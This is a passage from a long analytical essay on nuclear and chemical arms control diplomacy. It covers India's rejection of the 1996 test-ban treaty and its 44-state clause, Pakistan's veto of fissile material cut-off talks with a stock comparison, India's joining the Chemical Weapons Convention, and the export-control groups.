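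India later softened its first demand. In August Ghose said India wanted a commitment to eliminate the weapons within a reasonable period but was not prescribing a date, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). By then many delegates doubted that India was negotiating in good faith. Johnson reports that even non-aligned delegations became sceptical when India would not help them get disarmament language into the preamble. India had instructed its delegates in 1968 to find every concession insufficient, so the suspicion had some historical basis.

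### The clause naming 44 states

Most treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, from any states. Australia and several others wanted a similar rule for the test ban, so that no single government could hold it up. The United States insisted on ratification by all five nuclear-weapon states. It suggested that if the five had ratified but the treaty was still not in force after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining conditions.

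Russia, China and Britain insisted that the treaty take effect only when India, Pakistan and Israel had also ratified it. China did not want India to remain free to develop its weapons while China could not. British diplomats thought a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated outside the treaty. Pakistan supported the strict rule to bind India, and Egypt to bind Israel. Russia's position may have been partly tactical. A former American official told Johnson of a Russian memo proposing that the five conclude the treaty among themselves if the Conference failed, which suggests that Russia could have accepted a treaty without India.

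Naming three states outside the NPT might also seem to recognise them as nuclear powers. In March 1996 Britain floated a formula covering only states that no treaty barred from making nuclear weapons. Japan and South Africa objected that this would legitimise the three states. Israel feared that it would undermine its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would include all three.

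In his draft of 28 May, the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, first tried a list of 37 states that would host important stations in the treaty's monitoring network. India objected to the list as coercion and withdrew its stations from the network on 26 June. Two days later Ramaker replaced it with the final treaty's list of 44 states, which belonged to the newly enlarged Conference and had research or power reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This list includes India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Africa. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified it could hold a conference on how to bring it into force sooner, but the conference could not waive the condition or punish anyone.

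George Perkovich, an American specialist on India's nuclear politics, warned delegations in early June that India was unlikely to sign and that requiring India's signature would defeat the purpose of the treaty. President Clinton and the British prime minister discussed the clause at a summit at the end of June, and the British government told its ambassador to be more flexible. But by then Ramaker had presented his text, and the United States feared that reopening it would lose the whole treaty.

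On 8 August Ghose proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough to bring the treaty into force, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Her colleague at the United Nations, Prakash Shah, later said that this would have let a flawed text eventually become a treaty, according to a United Nations press summary (1996). The other negotiators refused, although the United States reopened the text that month to satisfy China on inspections, and Indian newspapers noticed the difference in treatment.

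### The move to New York

India blocked the treaty in the Conference in August. It also stopped the Conference from forwarding even a procedural report that did not contain the text. I. K. Gujral, the foreign minister, defended both steps in parliament and added that the General Assembly had its own rules of procedure (Gujral, 1996, *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*).

The treaty's supporters used those rules. On 22 August, moments before the final meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador broke off his speech of thanks to ask the secretariat to issue the draft treaty as an official document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later Australia asked the General Assembly to meet and then submitted a resolution to adopt the text in that document. The resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so India had no chance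 of amending it.

The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it. Ghose said India would not sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained the clause. The next day, the Indian delegation said it still wanted a comprehensive ban but that this text fell short, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996).

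Pakistan voted for the treaty but declined to sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. It had done the same with the NPT in 1968. So Britain's plan to isolate India had failed on the first day. The Assembly had overcome India's veto in Geneva, but the clause it adopted gave India another veto with no time limit.

### Why India refused

Critics of the clause argue, with some good evidence, that it turned a reluctant state into a determined opponent. India had been willing to host monitoring stations, a kind of cooperation that can gradually draw a state into a regime, but it withdrew them because of the first list. At a meeting that evening, the British ambassador reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. The Indian press followed the talks daily, and the treaty became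 a question of national sovereignty, which made signing it politically damaging for any later government.

The rival explanation is that India refused the treaty because it wanted to test anyway. The chronology Gujral gave parliament seems to support this, but it does not show that India refused before it came under pressure. He said India announced its refusal before the 44-state clause appeared on 28 June. The draft of 28 May had already made India's ratification a condition of entry into force, through its provision on monitoring stations, and Ghose attacked that condition in her speech of 20 June.

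The test preparations are stronger evidence, because leaders from two rival parties moved towards testing before any clause naming India reached the draft. P. V. Narasimha Rao, prime minister until May 1996, had prepared a nuclear test and then called it off. The Acronym Institute recorded that in early 1996 American and Indian newspapers were full of rumours of preparations at the Pokhran site. Atal Bihari Vajpayee took office on 16 May and, according to later reports that Johnson cites, immediately authorised tests. His government fell after 12 days, before it could carry them out.

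Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998. India tested on 11 and 13 May and announced that it had exploded five devices. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May and announced six. The Security Council condemned both countries and urged them to join the NPT and the test ban, and the United States imposed sanctions. Both governments declared that they would not test again, but neither made that commitment legally binding.

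India's statements after the tests also suggest that its objections were not absolute. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the General Assembly that India was discussing the treaty with other governments and did not want to delay its entry into force beyond September 1999. The treaty had not changed since Ghose rejected it, but India had now tested nuclear weapons. In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratification, and the pressure on India to sign faded.

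India's wish to keep testing possible best explains why it would not sign the treaty, but not why it also tried to block the treaty for everyone else. The likelier reason for its veto in Geneva is the clause that required India's ratification before the treaty could take effect. Under the 65-state rule that Ghose proposed, the treaty could have taken effect without India, and 148 states had ratified it by the end of 2008. India may have made the offer expecting a refusal, but it would have lost its hold over the treaty if the others had accepted. The clause also let India keep the whole treaty from taking effect, a power it had not asked for.

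### Moratoriums without a treaty

Of the nine named states that have not ratified, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Signatories risk little by supporting the treaty. China, Egypt and Israel spoke in its favour at a conference on its entry into force in September 2025, according to CTBTO (2025). Staying out does India little diplomatic harm, because even if it ratified, the other eight states would still prevent the treaty from entering into force.

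Most governments have behaved as if the ban applied. States carried out about 2,000 tests before 1996 and little more than ten afterwards, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) in the Russian daily Kommersant. India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all of the later tests, and North Korea has not tested since 2017. More than 90 per cent of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities are operating, according to Kommersant's explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. In 2006, when the network was only about 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's small first test. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

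The moratoriums are now less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order went to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether it meant explosions or missile flights. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. According to The Korea Times, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that one test could lead to others.

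In the autumn of 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. The experiment should help the United States detect the kind of test it suspects China of hiding, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. In a newspaper interview, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged nuclear-armed states to keep their moratoriums but said it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests. He said Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. India and Pakistan could resume testing without breaking any treaty, and an American or Chinese test would make it much easier politically for them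 to do so.

### A ban on making bomb material

While a test ban limits the quality of warheads, a fissile material cut-off treaty would limit their number by banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these materials, and both are hard to make. Verifying the treaty would require inspecting the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, including never-inspected plants in nuclear-armed states.

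In 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon found terms on which the Conference could begin negotiating. The Shannon mandate called for a verifiable treaty that applied the same rules to everyone and banned future production. Members disagreed about existing stocks, so the mandate did not mention them, but any delegation could raise the issue once talks began.

The talks have hardly begun since, and for the first decade of the deadlock Pakistan was not the main obstacle. After the 1998 nuclear tests, the Conference set up a committee, which met for a few weeks before its mandate expired at the end of the session. China then insisted on parallel negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. China dropped that condition in 2003, but the next year the United States said that nobody could effectively verify a cut-off and asked to remove verification from the mandate.

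In 2009 a new American administration accepted verification again. On 29 May the Conference adopted a full programme of work, with negotiations on a cut-off and discussions on disarmament, space and security guarantees. Pakistan joined the consensus, but within weeks it objected to the arrangements for carrying out the programme, and the session ended without any negotiations. From January 2010 Pakistan openly refused to let talks start under the Shannon mandate.

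Other members have tried several times to revive the programme. In 2011 the Chinese ambassador still called it a good basis for work, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Concluding plenary of the Chinese presidency*. Reaching Critical Will's *CD fails again* reports that a 2013 draft referring to the Shannon mandate had so little chance of being adopted that the president never put it to a decision. Pakistan has since hardened its position. For years it accepted an annual General Assembly resolution that mentioned the 2009 programme, while stating its reservations. In 2025 it voted against the paragraph that mentioned the programme and declared that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility".

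India's experience with the test ban helps explain why Pakistan blocks the process at the start. Under the consensus rule, Pakistan could let the talks begin, argue about existing stocks and veto the result. But when India tried to stop the test ban at that late stage, Australia took the finished text to New York. If a government blocks the programme of work, its opponents have no text to take elsewhere. Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador in 1996, saw the bypass at first hand. At the time, he accused India of using unrealistic demands as "a transparent device" to avoid a commitment.

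### What a freeze would fix in place

Pakistan's main argument is that a ban on future production would make India's advantage permanent. In 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that such a ban would leave out several tonnes of existing material, enough for thousands of new weapons. Readers can check the claim for the two countries against published estimates.

According to estimates in Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI chapter, India had about 0.73 tonnes of plutonium for weapons at the beginning of 2025, and Pakistan had about 0.62 tonnes. Pakistan also had about 5.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. India enriches uranium too, but for submarine reactors. It also had about 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, separated from the spent fuel of power stations and kept outside international safeguards.

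The number of weapons that a tonne of material could produce depends on warhead design, so the table's estimates are approximate. They are based on 4 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per warhead. For reactor-grade plutonium, which is harder to use, the figure is 8 kilograms, the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for one bomb.

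| Material at the start of 2025 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | 0.73 t, about 180 weapons | 0.62 t, about 155 weapons |
| Highly enriched uranium for weapons | None | 5.5 t, about 305 weapons |
| Weapon material only | About 180 weapons | About 460 weapons |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 11 t, about 1,375 weapons | None |
| All of the above | About 1,555 weapons | About 460 weapons |

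If a freeze counted only material meant for weapons, Pakistan would have enough for more than twice as many warheads as India. Its complaint therefore depends almost entirely on India's reactor-grade plutonium. The estimate of that stock is very uncertain, with a margin of 6 tonnes either way, but even at the low end of India's figures and the high end of Pakistan's, India would have material for about 765 weapons and Pakistan for about 600. The claim about thousands of weapons exceeds the central estimate for India alone, but not the upper end of the range.

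India says this plutonium is fuel for breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. IPFM, an international panel of independent experts, accepts that purpose in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), which puts the stock at 10 tonnes and classes it as not directly available for weapons. But such plutonium can in principle work in a bomb, and India has not promised to keep it out of weapons. Pakistan's military planners have to consider what India could do with it in a crisis lasting years, even if India has no plan to use it in weapons today.

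India's submarine fuel would be another gap in a treaty that banned production only for weapons. The stock is about 6.1 tonnes, enriched to perhaps 30 per cent. That is too low for a practical warhead, but further enrichment could turn it into material for roughly 100 weapons. Under such a treaty, India could keep making this fuel and separating plutonium for civil reactors, while Pakistan would have to stop most of its production.

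This explains why Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks. It prefers the name "fissile material treaty", without "cut-off", and has submitted its own proposal to the Conference, according to the *Statement by Pakistan at the General Debate of the First Committee*, published by its UN mission in Geneva. A treaty that put India's civil plutonium under safeguards would remove most of the gap. But if negotiators also required equal stocks of weapon material, Pakistan would have to give up more than India, a point Pakistani diplomats seldom mention.

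Delay also benefits Pakistan directly. NTI estimates that it produces enough material for 14 to 27 warheads a year. It has four plutonium production reactors, three of which have started up since about 2010, after the veto began. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) also describes its uranium enrichment capacity as expanding. A cut-off in 2010 would have stopped this programme just as it was growing. However, Pakistan's objections have become stronger as its stocks have grown, which suggests that it wanted more than time to catch up.

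### India's trade waiver and Pakistan's reversal

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on civil nuclear trade with states that do not accept full safeguards. Pakistani officials argue that the exemption made the imbalance worse, because if India can import uranium for its power stations, it can use more of its own for weapons. India's 2009 safeguards agreement also left its existing reactor-grade plutonium uninspected, and India has kept all its reprocessing plants closed to inspectors.

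The complaint is now a regular part of Pakistan's case. The *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from the country's UN mission in Geneva, accuses states of "double standards" for nuclear cooperation with a South Asian country that holds large unsafeguarded stocks. In a speech reported by the Daily Times, a Pakistani diplomat complained in the same terms about states that have vast stocks of their own and propose a cut-off that would require no sacrifice from them.

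The timing weakens the argument that the waiver caused the veto, because Pakistan accepted the programme of work eight months after the waiver. Its diplomats may have agreed before the armed forces, which control nuclear policy, had fully considered the consequences, but no public document shows whether this happened. The waiver more probably strengthened an existing objection and gave Pakistan a better argument for it. India was accumulating uninspected plutonium before 2008, so even without the waiver, Pakistan would have had reason to resist a simple cut-off.

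### Is Pakistan the only obstacle?

Since 2009 Pakistan has been the only state to block the cut-off talks openly, and its refusal alone is enough to stop them. The talks might not succeed even without its veto. Zamir Akram, a later Pakistani ambassador in Geneva, rejected the charge that one state was responsible for the deadlock. According to Dawn, he argued that the Conference also lacked consensus on nuclear disarmament, security guarantees and weapons in space. Pakistan supports immediate negotiations on all three, so other members are blocking those.

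A cut-off would affect the members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped producing weapon material long ago and hold large stocks. India, Pakistan and Israel are still producing plutonium, and North Korea is able to. These four would bear most of the immediate burden, much as the NPT's cut-off date favoured the states that had tested early.

China's position is less clear. It appears to have stopped producing fissile material for weapons by 1991, but *Strat View 2026* (2026), from CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, reports that the United States has told the Conference that China is the only one of the five without a declared moratorium. China's arsenal is growing, and its 2.9 tonnes of weapon plutonium are less than a tenth of the American stock. It has built two large reprocessing plants, officially for civil use. A verified cut-off would limit how far China could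 expand its arsenal, but as long as Pakistan objects, China does not have to say whether it would accept that limit.

The same is true of India and Israel. India has officially supported talks on the Shannon mandate since 1998, yet it continues to produce plutonium for weapons. Under a treaty, Israel would have to let inspectors into Dimona or explain why it refused, and it would find it hard to do either while staying silent about its weapons. All these states joined the consensus in 2009, but they agreed only to start talks, which committed them to very little, and each would have kept a veto over the result.

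This evidence supports Pakistan's claim that it is not the only cause of the deadlock, and it is consistent with the suspicion that other states also oppose a treaty but let Pakistan block it. It does not prove that any of them would block a treaty themselves, because Pakistan's refusal means they have not had to decide. Governments that want a cut-off could test these states by negotiating outside the Conference, an option diplomats were already discussing in 2011. They have not done so, largely because a treaty without Pakistan, India and China would restrict few states that still want to produce bomb material.

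On 17 August 2026 Pakistan itself took over the Conference's rotating presidency for the last part of the year's session. Its foreign ministry presented this as a sign of international trust in *Pakistan assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). The new president told the members that when passengers cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). His main task was to get all 65 members to agree on the Conference's annual report.

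## The Chemical Weapons Convention: accepting inspection under equal rules

India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996, a week before it voted against the test ban in New York. The convention lets foreign inspectors into military depots and private factories, and it required India to destroy weapons whose existence it had denied. The same government made both decisions, so a general dislike of treaties or inspectors cannot explain why it refused the test ban.

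### One set of rules for every member

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for states that already had the weapons by a certain date. Within 30 days of joining, each state must declare its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. It must then destroy the weapons, and destroy or convert the plants. The original deadline was April 2007, ten years after the convention entered into force, and members could extend it by up to five years for weapons. The United States and Russia, which owned most of the declared stock, took on the same duties as every other member.

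OPCW inspectors stay at each destruction plant while it operates. They also visit civilian factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The convention lists the chemicals of concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with little civilian use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Inspectors concentrate on the riskier sites. In 2009 they visited 41 per cent of the Schedule 1 facilities open to inspection, 25 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites and 7 per cent of the Schedule 3 sites, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010).

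A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state may get only 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse the inspectors, though it may protect sensitive equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council, the organisation's 41-member governing body, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, a single member can block a decision. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2015, which *The state practice of India and the development of international law* (Patel, 2015) attributes to a widespread fear of retaliation.

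States outside the convention lose some access to chemicals. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains, and since April 2000 the same rule has applied to Schedule 2. Outsiders can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals if their governments certify how the buyers will use them. The bans cover only a small part of the trade in scheduled chemicals by weight. In 2008 members reported trading about 308,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals with one another but only 5,800 tonnes of Schedule 2, according to OPCW figures.

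### India declares a stockpile it had denied

India told the UN secretary-general in 1989 that it had no chemical weapons. On 19 August 1992 India and Pakistan signed a joint declaration promising not to develop, possess or use such weapons. The text, reproduced in NTI's *India-Pakistan Agreement on Chemical Weapons* (1992), also reaffirmed "their respective unilateral declarations of non-possession". India signed the convention in January 1993 and was among the 65 states whose ratifications brought it into force on 29 April 1997. In May the other members elected India as the first chair of the Executive Council.

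In June 1997 the Indian government announced that it had declared a stockpile after all. According to NTI's *India Chemical Overview*, it consisted of 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. The stockpile broke India's promise to Pakistan, whenever the weapons were made. Patel infers from the 1992 declaration that India may have made them after signing it. An older account that Patel cites dates production to the Cold War, in which case India's 1992 statement was already false.

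The government told Indians that it could change its mind. According to Rediff's *India complies with Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the defence ministry said India would reverse the decision if it harmed national security, and members can leave the convention on 90 days' notice. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CWC Developments* (1997) reported that I. K. Gujral, by then prime minister, told parliament in August that India could still manufacture the weapons and that "this by itself is a deterrent". He added that destruction would be gradual, so India could reconsider. The other members did not punish India for its earlier denials, and it kept the chair.

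### Destruction and inspection

By March 2006 India had destroyed 53 per cent of its chemical weapons stock, including all the filled shells, according to IDSA's *India and its Obligations*. That December the convention's members gave it two more years, until 28 April 2009. India finished on 16 March 2009, the third state to do so, and then demolished its last production plant, which it had temporarily converted to destroy the weapons.

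The OPCW's summary for 2009 does not give a total for India, but its other figures are consistent with 1,044 tonnes. By the end of that year, members had destroyed 39,245 tonnes of the most dangerous category of weapons. Subtracting the American and Russian shares leaves about 1,670 tonnes for India, Albania and one state that the OPCW does not name. The same method gives about 16 tonnes for India in 2009, so India had nearly finished destroying its weapons before the year began.

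At that point the United States had destroyed 69 per cent of its most dangerous weapons and Russia 46 per cent. American officials had just disclosed that their country would not finish before 2021, nine years after its final deadline. In *Chemical Weapons*, an article in The Times of India, Chellaney (2009) concluded that India had been too hasty. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023. Countries complied unequally with the same rules, though India had a much easier task, with about 1.5 per cent of the world's declared stock.

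Inspectors in India now deal mainly with industry. India declared 679 chemical plants for 2024, according to NACWC, the government body that carries out the convention there. Tuhin (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kumar Tuhin*, welcomed a plan to raise the number of industry inspections worldwide to 241 a year by 2027, but said that inspections must not hold back economic development. That increase is now in doubt because the head of the OPCW asked all its divisions in November 2026 to pause operations from 1 December. Members had left about a quarter of the budget unpaid, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026).

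India is much warier of inspections it cannot predict. It has opposed the use of challenge inspections, often alongside China, Iran and Pakistan. Its 2000 law lets the government refuse an inspection it considers contrary to national security or economic interests, although Patel points out that these interests cannot override India's duties under the convention. In 2018 India joined Russia, China and South Africa in voting against a proposal to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. India objected that the sponsors had not consulted enough and that the change gave the organisation's head unchecked powers, according to Zee News' *India rejects anti-chemical weapons draft, says consultations were incomplete*. The proposal passed anyway, because members can decide by a two-thirds vote when they cannot reach consensus.

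### Pakistan follows

India's disclosure gave Pakistan a good reason to stay out of the convention, because India had assured Pakistan in writing that it had no chemical weapons and then declared more than a thousand tonnes. Pakistan nevertheless ratified the convention four months later, on 28 October 1997. It has declared no stockpile, and IDSA's *India and its Neighbours* says the extent of any Pakistani programme is not publicly known. The Federation of American Scientists repeats an unconfirmed report that Pakistan used chemical weapons against Indian troops on the Siachen glacier.

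Pakistani commentators still resent the episode. An article in The Express Tribune complained that other governments had forgotten India's "untrustworthy behaviour" when they admitted it to a chemical export-control group in 2018. But staying out of the convention in 1997 would have gained Pakistan little. India had already committed to destroying its stock under inspection, and as a member Pakistan could demand a challenge inspection in India if it suspected further cheating. Pakistan had refused to join the NPT and the test ban as long as India stayed out. India joined the chemical convention without waiting for Pakistan, which followed within 14 months.

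### Israel and North Korea stay out

Israel signed the convention in January 1993 but has never ratified it, so inspectors have no right of access there. Its officials neither confirm nor deny that it has chemical weapons. In 2013 they said Israel would ratify only after others in the region had joined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel also facing questions about chemical weapons*. Syria joined that year, but Egypt has still not signed. Before the convention took effect, Egypt urged all Arab states to reject it unless Israel accepted the NPT, according to Iran Watch's *Israeli Policy on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Egypt's demand tied the convention to Israel's nuclear arsenal, which Israel would not discuss.

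Israel now argues that its neighbours cheat. Eshcar (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nadav Eshcar*, told the convention's members that Israel shares their goals, and accused Iran, a member, of secretly making weapons from pharmaceutical agents. Syria's record partly supports the general argument. The OPCW concluded that Syria had failed to declare all its weapons. Inspectors found a large undeclared quantity only in May 2026, with help from the government that replaced the Assad regime, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. But staying out of the convention does not protect Israel from cheating, and it prevents Israel from requesting a challenge inspection in Iran.

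Challenge inspections may also be part of why Israel stays out. If it ratified, any member, including Iran, could request one at Dimona. Israel could shield its nuclear secrets from the inspectors, but it would have to let them onto the site. India accepted a similar risk from Pakistan, although its 2000 law suggests it was uncomfortable doing so.

North Korea has neither signed the convention nor accepted any inspection under it. In December 2024 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on the convention, which passed by 161 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. That vote is weak evidence of its attitude to the ban itself, because the resolution condemned the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and chemical attacks in Syria, and Russia and China, both members of the convention,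 also voted against it.

### Why did India join?

Indian officials usually give equal rules as the reason. In its 1997 announcement, the defence ministry stressed that the convention did not discriminate. Banerjee (2015), a member of parliament speaking for India at the UN, called the chemical and biological weapons treaties a possible model for abolishing nuclear weapons. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because praising this convention is also a way of criticising the NPT. India also did not know, when it ratified, whether the rules would bind the countries with the largest chemical weapons stockpiles. The United States ratified shortly before the convention took effect, and Russia's parliament was still undecided that summer.

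India also lost little by giving up chemical weapons. It had a nuclear option by 1996, and General Sundarji, a former army chief, argued that a country able to make nuclear weapons did not need chemical ones. The stockpile supports this explanation, since less than 2 per cent of the mustard was in shells and the rest was in bulk containers. India also ratified more than a year before Pakistan, which it would probably not have done if it had relied on chemical weapons to deter a Pakistani attack. Still, India had made the mustard and hidden it, so somebody in the government had once thought it useful.

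A third possible motive is fear of the convention's limits on trade with non-members. According to Patel, the chemical industry produced about an eighth of India's industrial output and a sixth of its manufactured exports, and Indian companies made several of the listed chemicals. The defence ministry promised in 1997 to protect the industry's interests, but it could equally have meant protecting trade secrets from inspectors. The legal limits would have left most of the trade open, though Indian companies may have feared that foreign customers would avoid a country outside the convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) identifies another economic incentive, the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry. That support is unlikely to be what keeps India in the convention today, since India itself trains chemists from other member states.

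Comparing India with Israel helps test these explanations. Israel could have joined under the same rules, and its nuclear arsenal made chemical weapons just as dispensable. LobeLog's *Israel Should Ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention* argues that ratifying would not weaken Israel's deterrence. Israel also exports chemicals and has lived with the trade limits for decades. None of the three motives was therefore enough to make a state join regardless of its circumstances. India's circumstances were easier because its main rival had already signed the convention, whereas Israel's neighbor Egypt refused to.

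Comparing the convention with the nuclear test ban helps to show whether India joined because the rules were equal or because chemical weapons had little military value. The test ban also prohibits the same thing for every member, but India rejected it while it still wanted to test. This suggests that India accepts equal rules only for weapons it can do without. Indian diplomats would answer that the test ban let other states keep their nuclear arsenals, whereas the chemical convention required every member to destroy its chemical weapons. That difference is real, so the comparison cannot settle why India joined.

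Equal rules probably mattered most in India's domestic politics. According to Rediff, the government consulted all the parties before it disclosed the stockpile, and it could present the decision as a success for India's long campaign against discriminatory treaties. If the convention had let the United States keep its mustard gas, Gujral would have found it much harder to defend giving up India's, even if the army had little need for it.

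## The export-control groups: how India went from target to member

Any state could join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and India did so on the same terms as everyone else. The members of an export-control group, by contrast, choose whom to admit. India was outside all four of the main groups for decades, and members of two of them withheld goods from its nuclear and space programmes. Indian officials called this technology denial, the refusal of goods, knowledge or services to a state because it has a weapons programme or does not belong to a regime. By January 2018 India belonged to three of the groups and had applied to the fourth.

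### How the four groups work

The other three groups work much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines are informal, members issue their own export licences, and decisions require consensus. A single member can therefore keep an applicant out, but no group can punish a member that ignores the guidelines. The table draws mainly on *India and non-proliferation export control regimes* (Sood, 2018), a history by a retired Indian diplomat sympathetic to his country's case.

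| Group | Founded | What the lists cover | Members | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | 48 | Applied in 2016 | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, germs and the equipment to make weapons from them | 43 | Joined in January 2018 | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Rockets, drones and their parts | 35 | Joined in June 2016 | Application pending since 2004 |
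| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and advanced electronics, software and materials | 42 | Joined in December 2017 | Outside |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. The first, known as the trigger list, covers material and equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The second covers dual-use goods, which have both civil and military purposes. The NPT already requires safeguards on nuclear exports, but that duty does not extend to dual-use equipment or to knowledge such as reactor designs, as Argentina's ambassador told the 2026 review conference in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026).

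The missile regime focuses on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, enough to deliver a simple nuclear warhead. Members are supposed to refuse almost all sales of such complete systems, but may sell lesser parts and materials if the buyer certifies a civil use. The regime treats satellite launchers like missiles because the technology is largely the same.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. Its members tell each other about arms sales and refused licences. Its control lists cover computing, telecommunications and encryption, so of the four groups, it covers the subjects closest to the controls governments now place on AI chips and models. Sood points out that private companies developed much of this technology for ordinary customers, which makes it harder for governments to control than reactors or rockets.

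The Australia Group began after UN investigators found in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons made from materials it had bought through ordinary trade. Members discussed the risks of emerging technologies at the group's June 2026 meeting, according to *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

### The 1974 test and the suppliers' response

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada that ran on American heavy water, and both countries had provided these goods for peaceful purposes. According to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment article, the Canadian agreement may have allowed a "peaceful" explosion, but the American one did not. In 1970 the State Department had told its embassy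 in India that it considered developing a "peaceful" nuclear explosive equivalent to developing a weapon.

Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan. Besides India, they worried about French plans to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium and West German plans to sell Brazil key parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. France had not signed the NPT, but the others needed France in the group because it could have supplied whatever they refused to sell.

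The French and West German governments suspected that strict rules would shut them out of export markets, and the 1978 guidelines were fairly mild. A member could still sell India a reactor if India accepted inspections of just that reactor. Individual governments went further. Canada pulled out of a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan, which Indian engineers then finished, and the United States cut off fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai.

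The group was dormant until 1991, when the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1992 its members adopted the dual-use list and a much stricter rule on nuclear sales. According to the group's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), members would supply trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. The NPT's cut-off date put India in that category. To buy these goods, India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors, so the rule in effect banned new nuclear sales to it.

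### What denial did

The ban eventually caused a fuel shortage. India has little good uranium ore, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's uranium reserves and production, according to Patil and Vishwanathan in *India's approach to global export control regimes*. Russia supplied fuel for Tarapur in 2001, arguing that the station would otherwise be unsafe, but pressure from other members kept it from doing so again in 2004. Indian nuclear power stations ran at more than 80 per cent of capacity in 2003–04 but only about 50 per cent in 2007–08.

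But the ban did not stop India's weapons programme. India tested again in 1998, six years after the group adopted the rule. A weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so the government could let electricity output fall and still make plutonium for warheads.

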